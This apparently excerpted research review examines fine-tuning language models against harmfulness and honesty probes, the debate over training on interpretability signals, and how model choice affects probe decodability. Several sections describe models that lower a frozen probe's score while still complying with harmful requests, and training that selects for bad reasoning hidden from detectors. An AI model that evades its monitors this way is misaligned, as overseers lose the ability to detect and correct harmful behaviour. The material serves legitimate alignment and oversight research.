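A head learns from true labels, so its gradient pushes activations with different labels apart and makes the content easier to read, as in the hallucination detectors trained with their models. A penalty on a probe's score uses no label, so it pushes every activation it acts on in the same direction. The loss falls whenever the score falls, whether the model has become more honest or its dishonesty just no longer shows up along the probe's direction.

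### The penalty and its anchor

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, from September 2026, tests whether such a penalty can make a model safer or more honest when no other part of the loss asks for it. At each step, the model answers eight harmful and eight benign prompts (or, in the honesty experiment, eight that invite lies and eight that don't). Probes score every token of the answers, and the researchers update a LoRA adapter to lower

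L = (1/n) · Σ_t Σ_k max(0, 1 + z_k(h_t)) + β · L_KL

Here n is the number of answer tokens, h_t is the activation at token t, and z_k is the score of probe k. A positive score means the probe classifies the token as harmful or dishonest.

The first term is a hinge loss with a margin of 1. A token with a score of 2 adds 3 to the sum, one with a score of −0.5 adds 0.5, and one with a score of −1 or below adds nothing and has no gradient. The penalty therefore pushes activations a little past the probe's boundary at 0 and then stops. Cross-entropy would keep pushing, but the researchers got very similar results with it.

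The anchor, L_KL, is a KL penalty applied only to a fixed pool of ordinary, harmless exchanges, so the model can still change its answers to harmful requests. The weight β was 4 or 16, depending on the model.

The researchers compared several kinds of probe. A linear probe scores the activation directly. A nonlinear probe first computes φ(h) = ReLU(Eh + e), where E and e are learned and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and then takes a weighted sum of the result. Either kind can work alone or in a group of 16, called a polytope, which flags a token if any of its probes does. The activations that a linear polytope does not flag form a region with up to 16 flat sides.

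They also varied what happens to the probes while the model changes:

- A frozen probe keeps its original weights throughout.
- A continuously updated probe trains further after every model update, starting from its current weights.
- A retrained probe starts again from scratch after every model update.

Every update runs the same labelled texts through the current model to get new activations. The labels come from outside the model, so fine-tuning can change how the model represents the texts but not which ones count as harmful.

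### A shift across a fixed boundary

Suppose a linear probe has weights (1, 0) and constant 0, so its score is the first coordinate of h. Two harmful tokens score 1 and 3, and two benign tokens score −1 and −3. The harmful tokens add 2 and 4 to the penalty, and the benign tokens add nothing.

Now suppose training subtracts 4 from the first coordinate of every activation. The harmful tokens move to −3 and −1 and the benign ones to −5 and −7, so the penalty is zero and the frozen probe no longer flags anything. But the two classes are as far apart as before, and a boundary at −4 would separate them perfectly. The old probe's AUC is still 1, because the order of the scores hasn't changed.

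The September study found this pattern with frozen probes. The average scores of harmful and benign answers fell together until the harmful ones crossed the boundary. The probe loss went to zero, but the models still complied with harmful requests.

Updating the probe cancels the effect of such a shift. Once its constant changes from 0 to 4, the harmful tokens again score 1 and 3, and the penalty returns. Suppose the model then makes the first coordinate the same for both classes but leaves the second at 1 for harmful tokens and −1 for benign ones. The content is still linearly decodable, because a refitted probe can use the weights (0, 1), which are at 90 degrees to the old ones. In the experiments, the updated and retrained probes rotated by up to about 90 degrees from their starting direction.

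Probes fitted to the same model can point in very different directions, so such a large angle doesn't mean that fine-tuning reorganised the model's entire representation of harm. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) fitted ten probes to different samples of 500 responses from one unchanged model. The average cosine between the probes' weights was 0.25, or an angle of about 75 degrees. The probes in the September study were fitted to the same texts each time, so differences between samples can't explain their rotation. But they also had thousands of extra fitting steps. Updating a probe on an unchanged model would show how much rotation those steps cause by themselves.

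The example also suggests why updated probes might change behaviour when frozen ones don't. The penalty's gradient passes through the activations, not through the choice of words, so the answers change only if the model's later layers respond to the altered activations. A frozen probe covers only one or a few directions, and shifting the activations along them may have little effect on those layers. Each time the probe is updated, it finds a remaining difference between harmful and benign text, so the penalty becomes more likely to reach directions that affect what the model writes. The researchers did not test this explanation.

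### Effects on harmful answers

For harmfulness, the study used Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which has no moderation mechanism, and Llama 3 8B Instruct, modified to remove its refusals. Both readily comply with harmful requests. The researchers fitted the probes at layer 19 to 750 harmful and 750 benign answers from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, and trained each model for up to 50 steps.

They measured utility as the average score on tests of knowledge, arithmetic and instruction-following, relative to the original model. Among the checkpoints in each run that kept at least 95% of the original utility, they chose the one with the least harmful answers to 100 prompts. They then tested it on 40 other harmful requests. A judge model scored the answers from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully useful for the harmful purpose). The table also gives the AUC of fresh linear probes fitted to each chosen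 checkpoint after training.

| Trained against | Mistral, harmfulness | Mistral, fresh AUC | Llama, harmfulness | Llama, fresh AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original) | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Linear probe, frozen | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| Linear probe, updated | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| Linear probe, retrained | 0.09 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Nonlinear polytope, frozen | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
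| Nonlinear polytope, updated | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.87 |
| Nonlinear polytope, retrained | 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.22 | 0.86 |

Whether the probe changes during training matters far more than its type. On Llama, the polytope probe did better than the linear probe when the probes were updated continuously, but worse when they were retrained. The same pattern appeared in a second evaluation on the same 40 requests, although individual scores differed from those in the table by up to 0.16.

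The drop in harmfulness is large, but the models rarely refuse. At the chosen updated checkpoints, at most 1% of the answers are explicit refusals. Some answers reinterpret the request, as when a model asked for a bomb tutorial gives a recipe for a "bomb dish". Others look compliant but contain nothing usable. A large share is broken text, such as endless repetition, especially from Mistral. A harmfulness judge gives broken text a good score. The penalty pushes the model out of the region that the probe marks as harmful, but doesn't specify what the model should write instead.

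Utility stayed high because the researchers selected only checkpoints that kept 95% of it. Both updated Llama models fell from 0.58 to 0.51 on instruction following, in a test of only 100 prompts. A higher arithmetic score made up for this in the model trained against the polytope, but not in the one trained against the linear probe. The models did not become noticeably more reluctant to answer harmless questions that sound dangerous.

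The new behaviour doesn't rely on refusing, so a procedure that removes refusals has little effect on it. The procedure changed the harmfulness of the updated checkpoints by −0.03 to +0.07, but raised that of the standard Llama 3 8B Instruct from 0.09 to 0.76. Further training easily undoes the new behaviour. Fine-tuning on 400 harmless conversations raised the harmfulness of the Llama model trained against an updated polytope from 0.09 to 0.83, while the standard model stayed at about 0.12. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning overrides the small adapter update that made the model safer, but they did not test this. The word lists that Dingeto made readable in Pythia-160M similarly became less readable once the heads were removed.

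### Effects on honesty

In the honesty experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-14B, a model that reasons before it answers. They fitted the probes to honest and dishonest answers from Liars' Bench, a collection in which some models were told to deceive. They applied the penalty at layers 20 to 35.

The test was MASK, a benchmark in which a model is first asked plainly what it believes and then pressured to state the opposite. For example, the original Qwen3-14B agrees that *Tyrannosaurus rex* existed, but when asked for an article proving that it didn't, invents whistleblowers and suppressed records. After training against a polytope, the model replies that the claim is false and describes the fossil evidence.

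The share of honest answers rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with an updated linear probe, to 0.70 with a nonlinear polytope and to 0.75 with a linear polytope. Utility stayed close to its original level, and the answers were coherent and relevant, unlike those in the harmfulness experiment. The three higher scores are probably somewhat inflated, because each comes from the most honest of up to 30 checkpoints, apparently chosen on the same 100 prompts that produced the score. But gains of 16 to 28 points are too large to come entirely from this selection.

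### Whether the content is still readable

Fresh probes detected harmfulness about as well after training as before. The largest drop in the table is 0.04. For honesty, the AUC was 0.99 before training and 0.98 or 0.99 after it. Fresh probes could also still detect the content in the models trained against frozen probes, and the behaviour of those models hardly improved. An auditor with only the original probe would have seen no sign of harm in them, but would have found it by fitting a new one.

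An old probe can also fail because of ordinary drift, so its failure alone is not a sign of evasion. In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026), an old probe failed after the researchers adapted a model's prompt without penalising any probe.

A fresh probe's AUC depends on the texts used to test it, and the main test uses stored answers from BeaverTails and Liars' Bench. A high AUC on these means that the trained model still represents harmful and harmless text differently when it processes text it didn't write. It doesn't show whether a probe can detect the harmful answers that the trained model itself still gives. An overseer would want to know this too, and those answers may be the ones whose activations look benign.

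The researchers also tested fresh probes on three other sets of texts for harmfulness, where the AUC was 0.91 or higher and at most 0.06 lower than for the original model. At least one of these sets consists of answers written by the original model, so it doesn't test probes on the trained model's own failures either. On MASK, where the gain in honesty was measured, fresh probes were already weak before training, with an AUC of 0.73, and had an AUC of 0.69 to 0.72 after it.

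All these figures are for the best layer in each model, which is not necessarily the layer the penalty acted on. When the researchers fitted probes at every layer, harmfulness remained readable almost everywhere. The exception was after retraining from scratch, when harmfulness became harder to read at some later layers.

A fresh probe applied to one of the trained Llama's harmless recipes gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". The study presents this as evidence that the harmful concept is still detectable. It also shows that the probe responds to a dangerous word in a harmless text, so a good AUC may partly reflect vocabulary and subject matter rather than harmfulness.

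### A probe penalty and a preference method for toxicity

Wehner and Fritz had already tried a milder version in October 2025. They asked Gemma-3-1B, a small model without alignment training, to respond to toxic online comments. A separate text classifier labelled each response as toxic or not, and they trained probes at layer 20 to predict that label from the average activation over the response.

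Their first method fine-tunes the model on toxic comments with the loss

L = L_LM + λ · p(h)

where p(h) is the probability of toxicity according to a frozen probe. The aim is to learn from unfiltered text without picking up its tone. Ordinary fine-tuning on the comments raised the share of toxic responses from 0.22 to 0.38. The penalty reduced this only to 0.35, with either one probe or ten used in turn. The test had 100 prompts, so the improvement amounts to three responses.

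The second method uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. For each prompt, the original model generated five responses, and a probe picked the least and most toxic. The comparison run used the text classifier to pick the pairs instead.

| Method | Toxic responses | AUC of fresh probes |
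|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, no penalty | 0.38 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning, penalty from one probe | 0.35 | 0.973 |
| Fine-tuning, penalty from ten probes | 0.35 | 0.957 |
| DPO, pairs chosen by classifier | 0.11 | 0.770 |
| DPO, pairs chosen by one probe | 0.14 | 0.926 |
| DPO, pairs chosen by ten probes | 0.15 | 0.992 |

The content remained detectable however the probes were used. With the penalty, the AUC of the probe used in training was 0.942, compared with 0.974 after ordinary fine-tuning, while fresh probes did at least as well as before. As Wehner and Fritz describe the procedure, the fresh probes were applied to responses written by the trained model, which makes this a more relevant test than one on stored text. They believe the penalty lowered all the scores but mostly preserved their order, much like the shift in the example above.

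The lowest AUC came from the run that used no probe. Wehner and Fritz suggest that learning from a probe's preferences encourages the model to keep the features that the probe reads. But DPO trains the model only on which response was preferred, whether a probe or a classifier chose it. No error signal passes through a probe in either case, so it isn't clear why a probe's preferences would have this effect. Each result comes from a single run, and Wehner and Fritz call the measurements noisy, so chance may account for much of the difference.

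They also point out that they can't tell whether DPO removed the toxic reasoning or left it in place behind polite responses. Toxicity is easy to see in the text, so an overseer doesn't need a probe to find it. Deception would be a better test of the method's value, and the September study has begun to examine it.

Other studies have found that models trained on probe feedback can learn to evade the probe instead of improving, depending on the probe's quality, the training algorithm and the regularisation.

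### The dispute over training on interpretability signals

Many people in AI safety think that developers should not train on such signals at all. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz named the practice "the most forbidden technique" in 2025. In *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, quotes an earlier form of the argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says that training against a detector of bad thoughts selects partly for better thoughts and partly for bad thoughts that are harder to detect. Byrnes agrees, and thinks the straightforward version of such training is almost certainly a very bad idea for language models.

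*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* compares the process to natural selection. Training removes the bad behaviour that the tools catch, and further training for capability produces more bad behaviour. Over many rounds, the behaviour that the tools miss accumulates.

In *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training* (2026), the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda argues that some goals, such as doing the right thing for the right reason, are easier to specify through a model's internals than through its output. He notes that all training optimises an imperfect proxy, and he sees no fundamental reason to accept training on behaviour but rule out training on internals. He also expects training to find whatever solution is easiest to learn, so a probe doesn't have to be impossible to fool, as long as fooling it is harder than learning the intended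 behaviour.

The strongest concern, in Nanda's view, is that interpretability should serve as a test set, kept out of training so that auditors can rely on it. Commenters on his post argued that a developer who trains on behaviour can still look for trouble in the model's written reasoning and then in its activations, but may have nothing left to check after training on the activations too. Nanda replied that interpretability includes many tools, and that breaking one linear probe does not necessarily break nonlinear probes or probes for other concepts. He also doubts that interpretability is good enough yet to be a reliable test.

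The September study uses its own results to answer the categorical objection. With frozen probes, the loss fell to zero while the harm continued, which illustrates the danger. Updating the probes improved behaviour, and fresh probes still worked afterwards. The researchers conclude that training on internals need not undermine later audits, and they agree with Nanda that the benefits and risks need more research.

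Their results also bear on a prediction of Nanda's. He expected regularly retrained probes to be more effective than frozen ones but also more damaging, because they put pressure on the model to become hard to probe in general. The retrained probes were more effective. The damage has not appeared in the overall AUC, although some later layers became harder to read after retraining. But each run had at most 50 steps, and Nanda claimed that repeated retraining would *eventually* break probing. The researchers leave the effect of stronger optimisation as an open question.

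Another approach is to keep the training signal away from the activations that the probe reads. Byrnes argues that the human brain does something like this, because its rewards depend on what a person believes but don't directly train those beliefs. He adds that training can still reinforce a way around the probe if the model happens to find one.

In a related approach, *Features as Rewards* trains Gemma-3-12B to retract or correct its own doubtful claims, and uses probes to score these attempts. During training, the probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the text, so the trained model can raise its reward only by changing what it writes, not by shifting its own activations. It could still learn to write text that the probes score too highly.

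After 360 steps, the reward probes selected successful retractions and corrections about equally well whether they read the frozen copy or the trained model. The complete system, which also uses probes to flag doubtful claims as the model writes, produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. The trained model alone produced about 10% fewer. Goodfire's researchers conclude that learning the intended behaviour was easier here than evading the probe, as one would expect from Nanda's argument, but they acknowledge that further optimisation might change this.

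*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* proposes a compromise in which a company that trains on interpretability signals runs its evaluations on the version of the model from before that training, and makes that version just as widely available. This protects the test set, but the two versions differ in the behaviour the training was meant to change, so an audit of the earlier one can miss problems that the training introduced.

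## How the choice of model changes what can be decoded

Most of the experiments so far compare a model with a differently trained copy of itself. Dingeto's RECAP model and its control, for example, started from the same weights and were trained on the same text, so the difference between them comes from the heads. Separately built models such as Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B are harder to compare because their developers chose different training texts, layer widths and tokenizers (programs that split text into tokens). Any of these could make a probe work better on one model than on the other.

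Models can differ in family (a series that one developer builds to a common recipe), size (the number of weights), width (how many numbers each activation has), training objective and training data. These properties usually change together, and few experiments vary only one of them.

### Seven base models with the same detector

Ridder and colleagues trained their hallucination detector on seven base models, with the head at the middle layer each time:

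| Base model | Approximate parameters (billions) | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270M | 0.27 | 0.783 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 | 0.861 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 1 | 0.873 |
| LFM2-1.2B-RAG | 1.2 | 0.833 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.2 | 0.885 |
| Granite-4.0-micro | 3 | 0.862 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 | 0.927 |

Larger models do better within a family. The larger Gemma's AUC is 0.09 higher than the smaller one's, and the gap for Qwen is 0.07. Family also matters. The three models with about a billion parameters differ by 0.05, and Granite scores below two of them despite being more than twice their size. LFM2-1.2B-RAG scores the lowest of those three, even though its developer tuned it to answer from documents, which is the task the detector checks.

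All seven models processed the same stored responses, which four other models had generated, so these differences can't come from some models producing text that is easier to check. They don't measure linear decodability, though, because the head is a nonlinear network. They were also measured after training, so they show how well each model can learn to separate fabricated tokens from the rest, not how well it separated them before training.

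### Reading another model's text

Obeso and colleagues did use linear readers, and they report results both with and without training the model. These are the AUCs on LongFact for all five of their models:

| Model | Linear probe, frozen model | Linear head, adapted model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.820 | 0.873 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.838 | 0.895 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.848 | 0.889 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.854 | 0.894 |
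| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.867 | 0.905 |

The lowest score with adapters is above the highest score without them, so for this content, training the model matters more than choosing among these five. Training also narrows the gap between the best and worst models from 0.047 to 0.032.

The ranking of the families is less certain. The detectors for the two Llama models were trained on about 25,000 labelled responses from all five models, while each of the other detectors was trained on 2,000 responses from its own model. The extra data could explain some of Llama's lead.

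Each detector in the table is scored on text written by its own model, so the score depends both on how well the model's activations separate true from fabricated details and on how hard its fabrications are to spot. To distinguish these effects, Obeso and colleagues ran each adapted detector on the text of the other four models. The AUC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the score on a model's own text. Detectors built on larger models did better regardless of which model wrote the text, and every detector did better on text written by smaller models. A larger model may state correct but obscure facts that a smaller one cannot recognise.

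The two effects work against each other when each model reads only its own text. Llama-3.3-70B is the better reader, but the text it writes is harder to judge, so its lead of 0.011 over Llama-3.1-8B in the table probably understates how much better its activations are for this purpose.

A detector can also be trained on text from another model. On Mistral-Small-24B, detectors trained on Mistral's own responses and on Llama-3.1-8B's had AUCs within 0.02 of each other. Obeso and colleagues conclude that the detectors mostly pick up signs of factuality that don't depend on which model wrote the text.

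A developer could therefore leave the writing model unchanged and run its text through whichever model's activations are easiest to decode, though this requires a second pass. This works for checking a date because the second model may also have learned the correct one. It would not work for content that exists only in the writing model's activations, such as an unstated plan.

Detectors can have nearly equal AUCs on two models but help one much more than the other. When Obeso and colleagues used their detectors to stop doubtful answers to SimpleQA questions, accuracy on the questions still attempted rose from 19.7% to 48.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 5.5% to 11.3% for Qwen-2.5-7B. Part of this gap comes from Qwen's lower starting accuracy, but the detector also helped Qwen less. The ratio of right to wrong answers roughly quadrupled for Llama and only roughly doubled for Qwen.

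### Size and semantic roles

Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, studied the effect of size by training four small language models from scratch on the same Wikipedia text. They looked for semantic roles, meaning who did what to whom. For example, given the sentence "The dog took a long walk in the park" and the question "Who took a walk?", the reader has to mark "the dog" as the answer.

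The reader is linear. One set of weights scores each token as the possible start of the answer, and another scores it as the possible end. The researchers compared three conditions:

- In the random baseline, the network's layers keep their random initial weights.
- In the frozen condition, the layers keep their weights from pretraining.
- In full fine-tuning, all the weights learn the task.

Scores are F1, which here measures the overlap between the predicted and the correct answer. To compare sizes, Griffiths and Musolesi define a normalised score:

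E = (F1_frozen − F1_random) / (F1_full − F1_random)

A value of 1 would mean that pretraining alone already gives everything that full fine-tuning achieves, and 0 that it gives nothing.

| Parameters (without embeddings) | 0.4M | 3.2M | 18.9M | 56.7M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Width | 128 | 256 | 512 | 768 |
| Random baseline, F1 | 24.2 | 25.3 | 25.5 | 26.1 |
| Frozen layers, F1 | 36.4 | 39.6 | 43.6 | 44.7 |
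| Full fine-tuning, F1 | 44.6 | 53.3 | 63.8 | 65.8 |
| Normalised score E | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

E falls with size because full fine-tuning improves faster than the frozen score, which also rises with each increase in model size. The lead of full fine-tuning grows from 8 points to 21. In the largest model, pretraining accounts for 18.6 of the 39.7 points above the random baseline, and the other 21.1 require changes to the layers. On this evidence, a probe can decode more from a larger base model, and training the layers also adds more.

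Fine-tuning also teaches the network to match a question to the right part of the sentence, so the 21 points don't measure missing content alone. But fine-tuning did change the activations a lot. On a similarity measure where 1 means identical up to rotation and scale, the deeper layers dropped to between 0.25 and 0.49.

A bigger problem is that the frozen condition fixed only the layers. The embeddings, which are the vectors that represent each token at the input, were still trained, so the activations could change and the models were not frozen in the sense used here. Griffiths and Musolesi allowed this because the input contains a separator token that the models had never seen used that way. In a stricter test, they trained only the separator's vector and the reader. The advantage over an untrained network then shrank to −0.5, 0.5, 2.7 and 3.6 points from the smallest model to the largest,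 and only the last two are statistically significant.

In the stricter test, dividing these gains by the distance from the new random baselines to full fine-tuning gives about zero for the two smallest models, 0.08 for the third and 0.10 for the largest. So E falls with model size if the embeddings can adapt and rises if they can't. However, a single trainable vector may have too little capacity to reveal what the smallest models encode.

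The study's separate linear probes avoid this problem because the researchers fitted them to the pretrained activations without any adaptation. At the best layer, the probes reached F1 scores of 17, 22, 26 and 31, from the smallest model to the largest. In absolute terms, roles therefore became easier to read in every test as the models grew. It is unclear how far this trend continues, because the largest model has only 57 million parameters outside its embeddings. It was also trained on fewer than two distinct tokens of text per parameter, about a tenth of what is usual for a well-trained model.

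Size also changed how the models stored the content. Griffiths and Musolesi looked for neurons that respond mainly to the agent (the one who acts) and set them to zero. This lowered F1 for agents by 8.3 points in Pythia-70M and by 1.5 points in Pythia-160M, and made no clear difference in Pythia-410M. The effect shrank similarly from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium. Larger models seem to spread the content over more neurons. This makes single neurons less informative, but a linear probe may still decode the content as well because it can add up weak signals from all of them.

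### Width

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of width. In the semantic-role study, width grew sixfold while the number of layers grew fourfold, and commercial model families also increase both together.

The model's width should matter if interference between directions makes long lists of content harder to make decodable. The bounds of Garg and colleagues and the large performance loss with Dingeto's 512 words both suggest that it does.

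Width also changes the probe, which has one weight for each number in the activation. With 500 labelled activations, the probe can usually fit even random labels at width 768, but not at width 128. The wider model has more directions in which the content might be readable, but a probe trained on it is also more likely to overfit. The probe's held-out score could therefore be higher or lower on the wider model for reasons unrelated to what the two models represent.

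### Objectives that look further ahead

A language model can learn to predict the next token without collecting its information about earlier tokens in one activation, because its attention layers can look back at any earlier position. This may be why it is hard to decode that information from a single activation in an ordinary model.

Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, add an objective that rewards such a summary. During training, a small extra network receives the last-layer activation h_t and the next token x_{t+1}, and tries to predict the model's next activation:

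ĥ_{t+1} = q(h_t, x_{t+1})

The total loss is

L = L_next-token + λ₁ · distance(h_{t+1}, ĥ_{t+1}) + λ₂ · KL

The KL term compares the next-token probabilities that the output layer computes from h_{t+1} with those it computes from ĥ_{t+1}. The method, NextLat, can also apply the small network several times in a row to predict activations further ahead. After training, the model runs without the small network.

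This objective resembles the one that erased content in Dingeto's stories, where the model made its activations easy to reconstruct by discarding what the reader missed. Constant activations would be perfectly predictable here too, but the next-token loss prevents them because no output layer could predict text from a constant. Teoh and colleagues also block the error signal at the target h_{t+1}, which they found worked better, so the model can't reduce the distance by moving the target towards the prediction.

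If training succeeds completely, h_t becomes a "belief state", which predicts the whole future of the sequence as well as the full history does. The output layer computes the probabilities of the next token from h_t. Given h_t and that token, the small network produces h_{t+1}, from which the output layer computes the probabilities of the token after it, and so on to the end of the sequence. So h_t must contain everything in the history that affects the future.

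The theorem concerns whether information is present, not whether it can be decoded linearly. A belief state could still store a fact the way the pair (a, b) stores the product ab, which can be computed from a and b but is not a linear function of them. The theorem also covers only information that helps to predict later tokens.

A small experiment, reported in a 2026 forum post, tested whether training small transformers to predict an agent's observations makes the agent's position linearly decodable. The agent moves around a grid and sees its own moves and the walls next to it, but never its coordinates. Many cells look alike, so the current observation usually isn't enough to determine the position. A model has to infer it from the sequence, for instance by updating (3, 2) to (4, 2) after a step east. After training, the experimenter froze each model and fitted a linear probe for the exact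 cell.

The decodability of the exact position was about 0.71 with ordinary next-token training and about 0.95 with NextLat. Two variants of multi-token prediction, in which the model predicts several future tokens at once, did as well as NextLat, so the benefit seems to come from predicting further ahead in general. NextLat produced a more compressed representation than the others, but this didn't reduce the resources the probe needed or make it more robust.

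A strong nonlinear probe could not recover the missing positions from the ordinary model either, so predictive training probably added information to the activation instead of just rearranging what was there. The ordinary model may still have been able to find the position, since the earlier moves remained available to its attention layers.

Making the models four times larger made the position harder to read in the ordinary model and widened the gap. The opposite happened with semantic roles. A larger model may be better at looking up information when it is needed, making a running summary less useful, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

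The results are rounded figures from one toy task. They would be stronger if the models were also equally good at predicting the next token, because a model that navigates badly may not keep track of its location. Unlike RECAP, predictive training needs labels for the content only to fit the probe afterwards, but the developer can't choose the content. The post's author suggests trying the approach on facts that an agent must remember from earlier in a conversation, such as whether a user has withdrawn permission for an action. They don't expect it to expose deception, because nothing in the objective rewards a model for revealing a hidden goal.

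### Training data

There is even less evidence on the effect of training data. Griffiths and Musolesi also fitted probes to GPT-2 Small, which has the same width as their largest model but was trained on about 80 times as much text per parameter, mostly from web pages. At the best layer, probes for semantic roles had an F1 of 31.2 on GPT-2 Small, compared with 30.8 on their own model. Semantic roles were therefore hardly any easier to decode from the model trained on more text per parameter, though the two models also differ in depth and tokenizer.

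The text used to fit the probe can matter more than the choice of model. On Llama-3.1-8B, Obeso and colleagues found that probes fitted only to short trivia answers had an AUC about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes fitted to long answers, regardless of the number of examples used. This gap is twice the range among the five frozen models. Probes fitted to long answers lost less than 0.05 on short ones.

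### Why models use linear form at all

Models from different families often store similar content linearly. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that the transformer architecture makes this necessary. The output layer is linear, and so is the step in which an attention layer copies information from one position to another. If content has to pass through a linear map, they argue, it must have the same direction in every context.

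Their proof is short. Suppose some weighted sum of the output scores gives the value of a feature in every context. The output scores are themselves weighted sums of the activation, so there is a vector w such that w·h equals that value. If two contexts share the value, then

w·h₁ = w·h₂, so w·(h₁ − h₂) = 0

Suppose the value of the feature "France" is the dot product of the activation with w = (1, 0), and "I went to Paris" and "I visited Marseille" produce the activations (2, 5) and (2, −3). The feature has the same value, 2, in both because their difference, (0, 8), is perpendicular to w.

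The proof assumes linear decodability, because it requires that a linear map can recover the feature. It shows only that a single direction then works in every context. Requiring the map to go through the output layer does little to weaken this assumption. A vocabulary has many more tokens than an activation has numbers, so weighted sums of the output scores can normally reproduce any linear probe on the last layer.

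A narrower version of the argument does hold. If the output layer gives tokens a and b the weights u_a and u_b, then

ln(p_a / p_b) = (u_a − u_b)·h

where h is the activation after normalisation. Whether "France" is a likelier next word than "Spain" is therefore linear in h by construction. A model that predicts well has to put whatever decides between them into linear form by the last layer. Adding a RECAP head extends the same pressure to content that the next word doesn't reveal.

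To test the role of the output layer, Saurez and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97 and replaced its linear output layer with a small nonlinear network. The model got about 95% of held-out problems right, but a linear probe on the same activations got only about 20%. With some random seeds, the model arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded. An accurate linear output layer therefore guarantees that the answer is linearly decodable, while a model without one may or may not make it so.

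This argument doesn't explain most of the content in earlier sections. An ordinary Pythia-160M has a linear output layer, yet a probe could rarely identify the word eight positions back. The argument also explains little about middle layers, where nonlinear steps follow. Saurez and colleagues acknowledge that it may not apply to features that work through nonlinear gating, such as those that determine which positions receive attention.

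Their own comparison of four models also suggests that architecture is not enough. They took the activation for a word such as "mammal" as the direction for that class, fitted no probe, and checked whether the directions could classify texts that didn't name the class. There were six classes in each case, so chance is about 17%:

| Content | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
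| Class of animal | 25.4% | 72.2% | 75.7% | 84.2% |
| Language of a text | 88.1% | 91.5% | 98.2% | 89.1% |
| Emotion in a sentence | 17.4% | 46.7% | 50.2% | 52.4% |

All four models have the linear connections that the theory relies on, but emotions can be decoded from GPT-2 Small no better than chance. The ranking of the models also depends on the content. Decoding works better on Llama-3-8B than on Mistral-7B for animals, but much worse for languages.

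These figures somewhat favour larger models, because each is the score of the model's best attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention layer) and larger models have more heads to choose from. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, and Llama-3-8B has 1,024.

### A fairer comparison

The choice of layer can also distort comparisons between models. In the semantic-role study, the best layer was 92% of the way through GPT-2 Small and 71% through GPT-2 Medium, but only 17% to 42% through the three Pythia models. Reading every model at its middle layer would have lowered decoding performance more for some models than for others.

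With the same settings, Llama-3.3-70B receives roughly five times as many adapter weights as Llama-3.1-8B because it has more and wider layers. Obeso and colleagues note that this may explain part of its higher score. Tokenizers also differ between models. One may split a date into two tokens where another uses one, which changes how much the date counts in a token-level AUC.

A comparison that controls for these problems could work as follows:

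1. Give every model the same texts, including equal numbers written by each of them, and report the results separately for each writer. Take the labels from an outside source and attach them to stretches of characters, not tokens.
2. Choose each model's tap on separate validation texts, from the same number of evenly spaced layers.
3. Fit the probes on equally many labelled examples, once at full width and once after reducing all activations to the same number of dimensions. The reduction could discard the content, so both scores are needed.
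4. Fit the same probes to shuffled labels and to an untrained copy of each network, to find out how much of the score comes from the probe and the architecture.
5. Train one copy of each model with heads and another without them on the same text, using equal numbers of trainable weights. Then fit fresh probes to both copies and to the original, and compare the gains at the same tax.
6. Repeat the training with several random seeds.

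The Pythia series would be a good place to start because its models all learned from the same data in the same order, so differences in data can't be mistaken for effects of size. Dingeto's word lists need no human labels and would work at every size in the series. Separating the effects of width and depth would require new models with the same number of layers but different widths. These models could also show whether interference causes the high tax for 512 words.
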